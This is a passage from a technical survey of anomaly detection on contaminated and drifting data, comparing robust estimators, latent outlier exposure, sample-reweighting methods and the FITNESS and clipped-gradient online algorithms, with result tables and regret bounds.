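The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of outliers that can make it arbitrarily wrong. For the mean and the standard deviation this is effectively zero, since a single extreme reading can shift either by any amount. The median has a breakdown point of 50%. So does the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from their own median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. A 99th percentile breaks down at 1%, so a threshold set at the 99th percentile of contaminated scores can be arbitrarily wrong once about 1% of them are outliers.

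The table compares the two pairs of estimates in the running example. The detection rates are for anomalies from N(4,1).

| Outliers in the reference data | Alarm level, mean and standard deviation | Detection rate | Alarm level, median and scaled MAD | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 95% | 2.33 | 95% |
| 5% from N(4,1) | 3.29 | 76% | 2.54 | 93% |
| 5% from N(10,1) | 6.08 | 2% | 2.54 | 93% |
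| 20% from N(10,1) | 11.59 | 0% | 3.53 | 68% |

With 5% outliers, the median and MAD give the same alarm level whether the outliers lie near 4 or near 10, because only the number of outliers and which side of the median they fall on affect the estimates. Both estimators have a breakdown point of 50%, but they become inaccurate before that. At 20% contamination they are still finite and usable, yet the detector misses almost a third of the anomalies. On clean data, they are also somewhat less precise than the mean and standard deviation. The MAD needs about 2.7 times as many readings as the standard deviation to estimate the spread of normally distributed data with the same precision.

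Most monitors record several quantities at once, and a median for each is not enough. A pump's load and vibration may normally rise together, so that high vibration at low load is a sign of trouble even when each reading is ordinary by itself. The standard measure for this is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)),

where m is the mean and S the covariance matrix, which records how the quantities vary together. Outliers distort m and S just as they distort a mean and standard deviation.

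The minimum covariance determinant is a robust replacement for the ordinary mean and covariance matrix. The engineer chooses h, between half and all of the n observations, and looks for the h observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. These form the most compact group of that size, because the determinant grows with the volume of the ellipsoid that the observations fill. The group's covariance matrix is scaled up, since a central group understates the full spread, and then defines normal together with the group's mean. The method withstands up to about 25% outliers when h is 75% of the data and almost 50% when h is near half, but the smaller h makes the estimates noisier.

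Trying every subset is impossible, since there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 75 observations out of 100. The usual algorithm starts from a small random subset, calculates its mean and covariance, keeps the h observations nearest to that centre, and repeats the calculation on those. Each round either lowers the determinant or leaves it unchanged. The result may be only a local minimum, so the algorithm runs from many random starts and keeps the result with the lowest determinant.

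The method assumes that normal data form one roughly elliptical cloud. Data from a server that is busy by day and idle at night form two clouds, and the algorithm may reject the smaller one. The subset must also contain more observations than there are measured quantities, or the determinant is zero. In practice, it needs several times as many observations as quantities. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) consider such estimators too computationally demanding and too rigid for high-dimensional security data such as raw network flows.

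### Latent Outlier Exposure

A neural detector has no single mean or covariance matrix to replace with a robust one. Builders often train it on the contaminated data, hoping that it will fit the normal majority first and leave the anomalies with high scores. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) call this "blind" training in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*. Their alternative, LOE, adapts the earlier technique of outlier exposure, in which the builder adds known outliers to the training set and teaches the detector to give them high scores. LOE instead uses the unlabelled outliers already in the data and estimates during training which examples are outliers.

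LOE trains one network with two losses. The normal loss, Lₙ, is small for inputs that look normal, and the anomaly loss, Lₐ, is small for inputs that look anomalous. In the simplest version the network turns an input x into a point f(x), and the losses depend on that point's distance from a centre c:

Lₙ(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖²

Lₐ(x) = 1 / ‖f(x) − c‖²

Minimising Lₙ pulls a point towards the centre, and minimising Lₐ pushes it away. If the label yᵢ of each training input were known, with 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous, training would minimise the sum over all inputs of

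(1 − yᵢ)Lₙ(xᵢ) + yᵢLₐ(xᵢ).

The labels are unknown, so LOE assigns provisional ones by ranking the inputs on Lₙ − Lₐ. An input at squared distance 0.25 from the centre has Lₙ = 0.25 and Lₐ = 4, so it ranks low at −3.75. An input at squared distance 4 has Lₙ = 4 and Lₐ = 0.25, so it ranks high at 3.75. The engineer must supply an assumed contamination rate ε̂, and LOE labels the highest-ranking share ε̂ of inputs as anomalous. Changing an input's label from 0 (normal) to 1 (anomalous) changes the total loss by Lₐ − Lₙ, so labelling the highest-ranking inputs gives the lowest total loss possible for that ε̂.

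LOE then holds these labels fixed and adjusts the network by one small training step. It ranks the inputs again with the adjusted network, assigns new labels and repeats the process. In the idealised procedure, neither training nor relabelling raises the total loss, so the process settles at a local optimum if the losses have a lower bound. The labels at that optimum may still be wrong. If the network initially ranks some normal inputs as likely anomalies, training pushes them further from the other normal inputs, which tends to reinforce the mistake.

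In practice, LOE ranks inputs within small batches. With ε̂ at 10% and a batch of 100, it always labels exactly ten inputs as anomalous. Even if 10% is the true rate overall, random batches will often contain seven anomalies or thirteen, so some labels are bound to be wrong.

The procedure described so far is the hard variant. The soft variant gives suspects a label of 0.5 instead of 1, so each contributes half of Lₙ plus half of Lₐ. With the distance losses above, this sum is smallest at a distance of 1 from the centre, so training moves a suspect towards that distance instead of pushing it ever further out. A normal input wrongly treated as a suspect therefore does less harm. After training, both variants score new inputs by Lₙ alone, because future anomalies may not resemble those in the training data.

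Qiu and colleagues compared the two variants with blind training and with a method that discards suspected anomalies and retrains. The table gives the AUROC of each method. All four used the same underlying detector and, on the image datasets, the correct contamination rate. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, and MVTec contains photographs of manufactured goods. The video shows a pedestrian walkway, where cyclists and other unusual sights count as anomalies.

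| Data and contamination rate | Blind | Discarding suspects | LOE, hard | LOE, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 0.850 | 0.891 | 0.929 | 0.925 |
| MVTec, 10% | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.954 |
| MVTec, 20% | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Video, 10% | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.868 |
| Video, 20% | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.596 | 0.792 |
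| Video, 30% | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.568 | 0.715 |

With clean training data, the same detector reached an AUROC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10 and 0.947 on Fashion-MNIST. Blind training at 10% contamination lowered these scores by about 0.04 and 0.10, and LOE recovered more than three quarters of the loss. On MVTec, LOE's advantage over discarding was smaller, and at 20% contamination its hard variant did slightly worse than discarding.

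The hard variant did worse than blind training on the video at every rate, and at 20% it lost 16 points. One likely reason is that consecutive frames of a cyclist look alike, so the anomalies form clusters that the network can learn as easily as normal frames. The soft variant is the safer choice on this evidence. It was the best of the four at all three rates, although an earlier video method scored about the same at 30% (0.717).

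They also tested 30 tabular datasets at 10% contamination. With the same detector, the F1 on a thyroid dataset rose from 43% with blind training to 82% with either variant. On a dataset of letters, the hard variant lowered it from 36% to 25%, while the soft variant raised it to 46%. On some datasets, LOE with contaminated data outperformed training on clean data, presumably because the hidden anomalies helped it draw the boundary. But they had made the hidden anomalies by adding noise to anomalies from the test set. They used a lot of noise to limit the leak of information, but faults in live use may still look nothing like the ones hidden in the training data.

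### When the assumed rate is wrong

The assumed contamination rate, ε̂, is usually a guess, because an engineer who knew the true rate would often also know which points were contaminated. Qiu and colleagues varied both the true and the assumed rate on CIFAR-10. When ε̂ was wrong by 5 percentage points, the hard variant lost at most 1.4 points of AUROC and still beat blind training. The soft variant beat blind training at every combination of rates, and it beat discarding as long as ε̂ was within 15 percentage points of the truth. It was especially robust when ε̂ was too high, because half-labels do less harm to normal inputs.

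This is encouraging, but CIFAR-10 is one of the datasets on which LOE works best. *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for LOE added to Deep SVDD, a detector that uses the distance loss described above. LOE raised AUROC from 0.726 to 0.783 on a set of retinal scans, but lowered it from 0.587 to 0.576 on CIFAR-100, from 0.759 to 0.721 on images of bowel tissue and from 0.661 to 0.635 on images of kidney cells.

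The assumed anomaly rate may be part of the explanation. In the set-up that Takahashi and colleagues describe in most detail, 250 of the 4,750 unlabelled images (5.3%) were anomalies, but they ran LOE with ε̂ set to 10%. If these four datasets had the same mix, LOE had to label almost twice as many images as anomalous as it should have.

The assumption is most wrong when the training data are clean, because every suspected anomaly is then a normal input. *RoCA* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied LOE's scheme to time series. It used only the normal loss for the first few passes through the data, so that an untrained network would not rank the inputs. On performance records from internet companies, with anomalies in 3.2% of the training windows, adding the anomaly loss raised F1 from 43.7% to 50.1%. On a collection with clean training data, it made no real difference (56.3% without and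 55.6% with). The gain on the contaminated data is uncertain, because results varied by 5 to 7 points between runs.

### Discarding suspects or reducing their weight

The simplest treatment is to discard suspected outliers. SRR ("self-supervise, refine, repeat") trains a detector, removes a share of the highest-scoring training inputs, retrains on the rest and repeats the process. This resembles the search for the minimum covariance determinant, but with a neural network instead of an ellipsoid. The method risks removing rare but legitimate states. If it removes a server's monthly backup from the reference data, the backup will probably raise a false alarm every month.

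Reducing the weight of suspect readings is more cautious than removing them. *Anomaly Detection under Contaminated Data* (Donne, Davis and colleagues, 2025) introduced WIRACAD, which repeatedly trains an autoencoder and gives each training input less weight the higher its reconstruction error. A doubtful reading keeps some influence and can regain weight in a later round if the autoencoder learns to reconstruct it, but real anomalies also keep some influence.

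Both treatments score an input with a model that was trained on it. Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber (2023), in *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, avoid this with a method called USDR. It splits the data into many overlapping subsets and trains a model on each. It then compares each input's average standardised error under the models that did not train on it with the average under those that did. An ordinary reading has many near-copies elsewhere in the data, so leaving it out makes little difference to the error. The difference is large for an anomaly, which is hard to predict unless the model has trained on it.

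USDR calculates these differences without ε̂, but the engineer still has to decide how large a difference justifies removal. Masking can also occur. If an anomaly has many near-copies, models trained without it still learn from the copies, so the difference shrinks. Ulmer and colleagues form their subsets from continuous stretches of time, which helps when a fault occurs in one episode, because a subset can leave out the whole episode.

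Bopeto, a method from Masakuna and colleagues, also does without an explicit contamination rate. It trains an autoencoder for only ten rounds. After each round it measures the cosine similarity between every input and its reconstruction, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For each input, it then calculates the standard deviation of the changes in similarity from round to round. While the network is still unstable, the reconstructions of anomalies should fluctuate differently from those of normal inputs. An isolation forest identifies the inputs with unusual fluctuations, and Bopeto removes them before any other detector trains on the data. The isolation forest applies its own cut-off, which still involves an assumption about the contamination rate.

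The researchers tested Bopeto on ten datasets, at nine levels of contamination each. Most of the tabular datasets came from network security. They report average improvements of 11.2% in F1 and 7.3% in accuracy. Older detectors received much of the benefit. On one intrusion dataset, average F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.80 for the local outlier factor and from 0.60 to 0.70 for an autoencoder. The autoencoder did not improve on four of the ten datasets. Cleaning became unreliable when contamination exceeded about 23%.

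Bopeto also removed inputs from data that contained no anomalies. It kept at least 90% of normal inputs, but in a set of 10,000 with 1% contamination, a 90% rate would mean losing 990 normal inputs to remove 100 anomalies. Two tables in the paper give different gains for isolation forests and the local outlier factor, apparently because entries are shifted by one column, and some p-values are greater than 1, which is impossible. The researchers also set thresholds on a fifth of the test data, which probably inflates the F1 scores.

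### Adding a few labels

Operators often have a few confirmed anomalies from past incidents. Training a detector to score these high and all other data low gives it conflicting signals, because the other data includes unlabeled anomalies of the same kinds.

Takahashi and colleagues remove this conflict by subtracting the anomalies' estimated contribution to the loss. Under the Huber model, the average normal loss over unlabelled data is (1 − ε) times the average over normal data plus ε times the average over anomalies. They estimate the last average from the labelled anomalies. Suppose the loss averages 1.45 over the unlabelled data and 10 over the labelled anomalies, with ε at 5%. Subtracting 0.05 × 10 leaves 0.95, and dividing by 0.95 gives an average of 1 for normal data, without any inputs labelled as normal. Training uses the absolute value of the difference because a flexible network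 can otherwise push the estimate below zero without limit.

With Deep SVDD as the base, this method reached an AUROC of 0.831 on the bowel-tissue images. Deep SVDD alone reached 0.759, and a version that used the labels but treated the unlabelled data as clean reached 0.763. On the kidney cells, the full method reached 0.731, Deep SVDD alone 0.661, and the version that assumed clean data 0.683. Most of the gain therefore came from allowing for contamination rather than from using the labels.

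The method also tolerated a wrong ε̂ better than SOEL, an extension of LOE that uses labels, because ε̂ only sets the size of the subtraction, whereas in SOEL it determines how many inputs count as anomalous. However, the subtraction assumes that the labelled anomalies are representative of the hidden ones. If the incident log contains only bearing failures and the hidden anomalies are leaks, the subtraction removes the wrong thing. The detector can still recognise some new kinds of anomaly because it still models normal data, and the tests included such cases.

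### A comparison on machine data

*Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on four public machine-health datasets. Two contain distinct faults (air-pressure system failures in Scania trucks and abrupt anomalies on 28 servers), and two contain gradual wear (in naval propulsion plants and in bearings that ran until they failed). Some of the researchers had developed one of the methods, WIRACAD. They did not test LOE, so the evidence on LOE comes from other kinds of data.

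In the first experiment, every method trained on and scored the same pool of data, and the researchers calculated AUPRC separately for each part of the pool. READ, in the last row, uses reinforcement learning to select its training data. This version received labels for 5% of the clean data.

| Method | Treatment of suspects | Naval propulsion | Scania trucks | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | None | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
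| SRR | Discards | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| USDR | Discards | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| WIRACAD | Reduces weight | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| READ | Uses labels | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

No treatment was reliably best. The plain autoencoder, SRR and WIRACAD each average about 0.55 over the three datasets. USDR had the best result on naval propulsion and the worst on the trucks. Labels helped READ greatly on the trucks, where it scored only 0.07 without them, but not on the servers. The researchers chose each method's settings using labelled data, so an operator without labels might get lower scores than these.

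The treatments can also require a lot of computation. WIRACAD may train between 12 and 50 autoencoders, and on the server data it took about 607 seconds, compared with 42 for the plain autoencoder. That is practical for a weekly refit but not for a small device that has to update constantly.

In the second experiment, the researchers raised the contamination rate and tested each model on separate data. The table shows how AUPRC on the Scania data changed compared with training at the original rate of 1.7%.

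| Method | 6.4% | 14.5% | 25.3% | 45.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | −21% | −29% | −30% | −55% |
| One-class support vector machine | −12% | −35% | −52% | −69% |
| Isolation forest | −1% | −3% | −6% | −14% |
| WIRACAD | −12% | −19% | −20% | −47% |
| USDR | −9% | −14% | −16% | −25% |
| SRR | −2% | −2% | +7% | +9% |

SRR held up well, as did the isolation forest, though from a lower starting point. The researchers raised the anomaly rate by removing normal data while keeping the same anomalies. Going from 1.7% to 45.9% meant removing about 98% of the normal records, and even at 6.4% only a quarter were left. Part of each decline may therefore come from having too little normal data, so the table probably overstates how much the same rate would hurt a detector trained on a large dataset.

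Results were less consistent on the server data. At 14.8% contamination, the plain autoencoder had lost 24% of its AUPRC, WIRACAD 23% and SRR 14%. The isolation forest, which was steady on the truck data, lost about half of its AUPRC at the highest contamination rate. On some servers, contamination had almost no effect at any rate.

### When anomalies are common, similar or gradual

SRR, WIRACAD and LOE all rely on anomalies being few and scoring high early in training, before the network learns to fit them. Bopeto relies on a similar difference in how the anomalies' reconstructions behave. This assumption is reasonable for isolated glitches but much weaker for a cluster of similar anomalies, because the network can learn a repeated pattern quickly even if it makes up a small part of the data. The cluster then scores low, and a method that ranks by score will treat unusual normal inputs as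 anomalies instead. The hard variant of LOE may have failed on the pedestrian video in this way.

Donné and colleagues tested whether the clustering of anomalies mattered across the servers, and their result points in the other direction. For each server, they divided the average distance between normal points by the average distance between anomalies, so a high ratio means tightly clustered anomalies. The plain autoencoder's AUPRC tended to fall faster with contamination on servers whose anomalies were more dispersed. The correlation was 0.40, so clustering accounts for only 16% of the variation between servers. They suggest that dispersed anomalies distort the model of normal more widely than a compact cluster, which has a local effect.

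Clusters could still be harmful despite this result. The anomalies stayed the same throughout the experiment, and only the normal data shrank. If the autoencoder had already learned a cluster at the original rate, the experiment would have measured little further decline. The ratio also does not measure how close the anomalies are to normal data, which affects how easily any method can find them.

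Gradual degradation leaves no gap between normal and anomalous scores. Suppose the last fifth of a bearing's record shows a steady decline, and an engineer discards the highest-scoring tenth of the data. This removes mostly the late stages of the decline. The early stages remain in the reference data, so the detector learns to accept the signs that would have given the earliest warning.

The experiments partly support this. On naval propulsion, SRR's AUPRC of 0.62 was well below the plain autoencoder's 0.77, which suggests that discarding did harm. On the bearings, which had no labels, Donné and colleagues measured monotonicity, which is the net rise in the anomaly score over a bearing's life divided by the sum of the score's upward and downward movements. A score that never falls has a monotonicity of 1. SRR beat the plain autoencoder on two of the three groups of bearings (0.40 to 0.33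 and 0.60 to 0.35) and lost on the third (0.26 to 0.31). WIRACAD scored higher than SRR on the first two (0.51 and 0.70) and lower on the third (0.24). The researchers think continuous weights suit continuous wear, which is plausible, but results varied so much from bearing to bearing that the evidence is weak.

In some records of wear, most of the readings are degraded. Donné and colleagues note that degraded readings made up 63% to 76% of the training data in the earlier tests of WIRACAD. That exceeds the breakdown point of the median, and a method that takes the most common pattern as normal could mistake the worn state for the healthy one. An engineer with such a record needs outside information about when the machine was healthy, such as the date a technician fitted a new bearing.

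## Why drift and contamination are hard to tell apart

The treatments for contaminated data work on a batch that has already been collected, but an updating detector gets its readings one at a time. An odd reading may be an outlier or a sign that normal behavior has shifted, and the detector has to determine immediately how much the reading should change its estimate of normal.

### The argument and its premises

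The argument that no detector can handle both drift and contamination well assumes that nobody labels the readings as they arrive and that the first readings after a change look like outliers. It also assumes that a detector must give weight to readings that do not fit its current estimate in order to adapt, but must give those same readings little weight in order to resist contamination. If all of these assumptions hold, anything that makes a detector follow drift faster also makes it easier for outliers to mislead it.

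Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online robust non-stationary estimation*, show why drift and contamination are hard to tell apart, using a noise-free stream in which every reading is 0 until the last K, which are all R. Either normal has moved to R, or normal is still 0 and the last K readings are corrupted. A detector receives the same data in both cases, so it makes the same estimates. The distances from any estimate to 0 and to R add up to at least R, so in one of the two cases the total error over those K readings is at least RK/2, regardless of the detector's model or computing power.

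New readings look like outliers after a sudden jump, but not during gradual drift. If the mean moves by 0.001 per reading and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the mean takes 1,000 readings to move by one standard deviation, and each of those readings looks ordinary. A detector could ignore everything more than 3 units from its estimate and still follow the drift, so it can handle distant outliers and slow drift at the same time. Outliers close to normal readings and faults that develop slowly are still hard to tell apart from harmless drift, because they pass the same test.

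How long a change lasts also helps distinguish drift from contamination, but a detector must wait longer to tell them apart when outliers come in bunches. If outliers arrive independently and make up 1% of readings, the chance that five given readings in a row are all outliers is one in ten billion, so such a run almost certainly means that something has changed. But Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy point out that corrupted readings usually come in bunches, for example when a machine fails. If a sensor reports once a minute and can be stuck for two hours before anyone notices, 120 odd readings in a row may be a single fault. A detector that waits longer than that before adapting will raise false alarms for at least two hours after every harmless jump.

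A detector can also use a running median instead of accepting or rejecting each reading outright. The median of the last 101 readings stays within the range of the old readings as long as no more than 50 are outliers, and it moves to a new level once 51 readings are at that level. It therefore resists short bursts of outliers but follows lasting changes. The engineer still has to choose the window length, and so decide how long a burst can last before the median follows it.

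Labels do the most to help operators tell drift from contamination, and many operators have a few. After a harmless jump in a pump's readings, nearly every reading raises an alarm. One inspection that finds the pump healthy can establish that the jump was harmless, even when thousands of unlabelled readings can't. But if operators inspect only after alarms, they will miss a slow fault that the detector has absorbed into its estimate of normal, because it raises no alarm. Occasionally inspecting machines that seem fine would catch some of these faults.

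The argument therefore proves only that some error is unavoidable without labels after a sudden change, and that the size of this error depends on how long corruption could last.

### Total drift, corrupted readings and regret

Sankararaman and colleagues formalized the problem in the FITNESS paper. In their model, a stream has T readings, and an adversary may change up to K of them by any amount. The detector re-estimates the parameter that describes normal data before it scores each reading, and it gets no feedback.

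Total drift, Φ, is the sum of the changes between consecutive distributions. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, it can be measured by adding up the movements of the mean, so a mean that rises by 5 and falls back has a total drift of 10. Regret is the summed distance between the estimate and the true parameter, and FITNESS counts it only at uncorrupted readings. If regret grows more slowly than the length of the stream, T, the average error per reading shrinks towards zero. This is the paper's standard of success, and two lower bounds show when it cannot be met.

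The bound for corruption applies even without drift. For some constant c, and with a probability of at least two thirds, regret is at least

c · (K/T) · (T − K).

Even with access to the whole stream, no method can reliably estimate a mean more closely than a constant c times the share of corrupted data. With 5% corruption and 10,000 readings, regret is at least 475c. If the share stays at 5%, the average error does not shrink, however long the detector runs. Many real monitors have a roughly constant contamination rate, so they cannot meet the paper's standard, although their error may be small enough in practice.

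The bound for drift applies even without corruption. There are streams on which the expected regret of every detector is at least

(1/24) · T^(2/3) · Φ^(1/3).

The proof divides the stream into blocks of H readings. In each block the mean is either 1/(4√H) or −1/(4√H), and these values are so close that a detector cannot reliably tell which is correct from H noisy readings. The expected error per reading is at least 1/(12√H), even if the detector knows where the blocks begin. Shorter blocks cause larger errors but require more total drift, and a drift budget of Φ allows blocks as short as roughly (T/Φ)^(2/3) readings. Multiplying the error per reading by T gives the bound.

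### The best window for a steady drift

A simple calculation leads to the same powers. Suppose the mean rises by r per reading, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the detector averages the last w readings. The average lags behind the current mean by about rw/2, because the typical reading in the window is w/2 steps old. Noise gives the average a variance of 1/w. The mean squared error is therefore

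r²w²/4 + 1/w.

Setting the derivative, r²w/2 − 1/w², to zero gives

w = (2/r²)^(1/3).

For r = 0.001, the best window is about 126 readings.

| Window | Error from lag | Error from noise | Combined (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| 126 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

At the best window, the combined error is about 1.09 · r^(1/3). The total over T readings is about 1.09 · T · r^(1/3), which is proportional to T^(2/3)Φ^(1/3) because the total drift is Φ = rT. When drift is steady, the total error of a plain average with the right window therefore grows at the same rate as the lower bound. If the drift were a thousand times slower, the best window would be a hundred times longer and the error a tenth as large.

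The engineer rarely knows r. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the same trade-off for learning in general and explains that earlier methods needed a known limit on the drift.

Outliers have little bearing on the choice of window length, because a longer window dilutes each outlier but also retains it for longer. An outlier 10 units away shifts a 126-reading average by 0.08 for 126 steps and a 10-reading average by 1 for 10 steps, so the summed error is 10 in both cases. If a steady 5% of readings are outliers from N(4,1), the average shifts by 0.2 whatever the window length, which is more than the combined error from drift and noise at the best setting. Resisting outliers requires a different estimator or a rule for which readings to average.

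### Two simple rules that fail

A fixed window is the obvious design, and it works tolerably if the engineer knows roughly how much drift to expect. But on data that do not change, its error stops shrinking once the window is full. With a window of 100 and unit noise, the average absolute error is 0.08 after both a thousand and a million readings, whereas an average of all readings would have an error of 0.0008 after a million. Over those million readings, the regret is about 80,000 for the fixed window and 1,600 for the full average.

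The other rule keeps a growing buffer of readings that the detector did not flag as anomalous when they arrived. Some practical updating detectors use a version of it, since it seems to keep outliers out while letting the estimate improve. Suppose the buffer accepts readings within 4 units of its mean, and the normal level then jumps from 0 to 10. A new reading gets in only if noise pushes it 6 standard deviations down, a chance of about one in a billion. The buffer's mean therefore stays near 0, and the detector raises an alarm on practically every normal reading from then on. Sankararaman and colleagues prove that for any acceptance distance there is a jump that causes this, with regret proportional to T even without corruption.

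Under gradual drift, the failure still happens, but later. The buffer never discards anything, so its mean moves only about half as far as the normal readings do. If they drift by 0.001 units per reading, then after 8,000 readings new ones are centred about 4 units from the buffer's mean, and the buffer starts rejecting half of them.

### The FITNESS window rule

FITNESS chooses a new window for every reading. It starts with the newest reading, Xₜ, and extends the window backwards one reading at a time. It continues as long as the mean of the last j readings satisfies

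|mean of last j − Xₜ| ≤ c(1 + 2/√j),

where c depends on the noise, the number of measured quantities and the desired confidence. The estimate of normal is the mean of the resulting window. The 1 in the tolerance allows for noise in Xₜ, and the part that shrinks with j allows for noise in the mean.

If c is 3 and the data are steady, the whole history usually passes the test and the detector averages all of it. If the normal level jumps from 0 to 20, the mean of the last two readings is 10, which is 10 units from the newest reading and outside the tolerance of 7.2. The window shrinks to one reading and the estimate moves to 20 immediately. If the 20 was a lone outlier, the next reading is near 0 and the window is again one reading. By the third normal reading after the outlier, the window extends past it, because one odd value among four or more no longer moves the mean enough to fail the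 test.

The paper proves that regret grows roughly as √T on steady data, and as √(TK) with large corruptions and no drift. It also claims that under steady drift of unknown size, regret is proportional to T^(2/3)Φ^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. That would match the lower bound, but the proof has a gap, because it shows only that if the window stops growing, the average has moved away from the current mean. The guarantee requires the window to stop growing whenever the average has moved away.

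FITNESS compares each average with a single noisy reading, so its tolerance never falls below c. With c = 3 and a drift of 0.001 per reading, the window typically grows to about 6,000 readings and the estimate lags by about 3 units, compared with an error of 0.109 for the best window. FITNESS still had lower regret than the fixed windows in the paper's simulation, where the mean at time t was √t and 2% of the readings were corrupted.

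Mazzetto and Upfal avoid this with an algorithm that compares the mean of the last r readings with the mean of the last 2r. It doubles the window from r to 2r as long as the two means differ by less than a tolerance that shrinks roughly as 1/√r. In the example, with a tolerance of 4/√r, it would stop at 512 readings, with an error of about 0.26. The constants in their proof are larger and would lengthen the window. The algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the drift, and its error is always within a constant factor of the best available. This guarantee does not cover corrupted readings, and one extreme outlier in recent data can cut the window short.

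For real data, Sankararaman and colleagues use a more general version of FITNESS that estimates the noise with a robust covariance estimator, tries windows of up to 2,000 readings in steps of 100, and updates an existing detector on the window it selects. They tested it with an autoencoder and with an isolation forest. The table lists AUPRC scores. The offline forest had access to the whole dataset.

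| Detector | Thyroid | Satellite, random order | Satellite, sorted by class | Network attack | Server telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FITNESS, autoencoder | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| FITNESS, isolation forest | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Best of five other updating detectors | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Offline isolation forest | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
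| Share of anomalies | 0.025 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.16 | 0.012 |

One of the two FITNESS versions beat the other updating detectors on four of the five streams. On the network attack, a detector called RSHash did slightly better, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. The offline forest did best on the thyroid data and both satellite streams, so updating made detection worse where the full dataset represented normal data fairly well. The offline forest did worse on the network data, which the researchers attribute to the large share of anomalies there.

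The choice of underlying detector mattered more than these comparisons suggest. On the telemetry, the autoencoder version was the best of all and the forest version was at chance level. On the randomly ordered satellite data, the forest version did well and the autoencoder version was barely above chance, so an operator without labels would not know which to pick.

### Clipped gradient descent

FITNESS searches through its history at every step. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy study a cheaper method that stores only the current estimate, θ. Each reading produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would fit that reading better. Clipped stochastic gradient descent limits the gradient's length to λ and then takes a small step:

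θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · clip(gradient, λ).

If a step takes the estimate outside a preset range, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed value. When the method estimates a mean, the gradient is the distance from the reading to the estimate. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a clipping threshold λ of 5, a reading 4 units away moves the estimate by 0.04, and a reading 1,000 units away moves it by 0.05.

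Clipping limits the harm one outlier can do without ignoring it completely. After the readings jump from 0 to 10, the estimate moves by 0.05 per reading for the first 100 readings, then closes 1% of the remaining gap with each reading. The buffer would never have recovered from this jump. But a run of outliers affects the clipped estimate in the same way as a jump, so 20 in a row would shift it by 1 unit.

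The learning rate determines how quickly old readings lose influence. A rate of 1/t gives the plain average of all readings, which is ideal for steady data, but after 10,000 readings each new one has a weight of only 0.0001. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy construct a stream of T readings, with a total drift of no more than 2 log T, on which a rate of about 1/t leads to regret of at least T/3. But with a constant rate that does not depend on T, noise keeps moving the estimate however long the data stay steady. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy therefore set the rate in proportion to T^(−α), with α between 0 and 1.

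The window calculation also gives a good value for the rate η. Under steady drift and without clipping, the estimate lags by about r/η and has a noise variance of about η/2. The best rate is therefore (4r²)^(1/3), which is 0.016 for r = 0.001. The resulting error is 0.109, the same as for the best window. If the total drift Φ is fixed, r is Φ/T, so the best rate falls as T^(−2/3).

For α = 2/3 and noise whose extremes are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, the paper's regret bound has four terms, leaving out constants and logarithms:

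T^(2/3)Φ + T^(5/6)√Φ + T^(2/3) + T^(1/3)K.

The terms with Φ come from drift, the third from noise and the last from corruption. Their sum is well above the lower bounds. For a million readings with a total drift of 10 and no corruption, the terms add up to about 426,000, while T^(2/3)Φ^(1/3) is about 21,500. Nobody has shown whether a better analysis or a better algorithm could close the gap.

A second bound covers noise with frequent extreme values and does not require the engineer to know how noisy the data are, but it is much weaker. With α = 1/2, its corruption term is T^(3/4)K and one of its drift terms is T^(11/12)√Φ. For a million readings, again ignoring constants, these terms stay below T only if there are fewer than about 32 corrupted readings and the total drift is below about 10, whereas the running example would have 1,000 anomalies in that many readings.

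Both bounds also assume that the true parameter lies within a known, finite range. Regret here counts every reading, including the corrupted ones, so the two-version argument applies, and an adversary can make R as large as the range allows. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) reports in its abstract that without such a range, existing algorithms can have extremely high regret from very little corruption.

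In simulations of 10,000 steps, the best α fell as drift increased, as the theory predicts. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy also tested anomaly detection directly, on a stream of 11,811 slowly rotating images of handwritten digits that showed zeros, then ones, and so on up to nines. About 5% were anomalies, meaning digits other than the current one. An autoencoder took one clipped step per image, and its AUPRC peaked at an α of about 0.5 and fell towards either extreme.

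### Losses that ignore distant readings

Clipping gives every distant reading the same limited influence. Barik, Krishna and Tan (2026), in *Dynamic Regret in Outlier-Oblivious Online Optimization using Nonconvex Robust Losses*, go further with a loss called LEARN, under which a reading's influence fades as it gets further away. If f is the ordinary loss, the new loss is

g = −a · log(exp(−f/a) + b),

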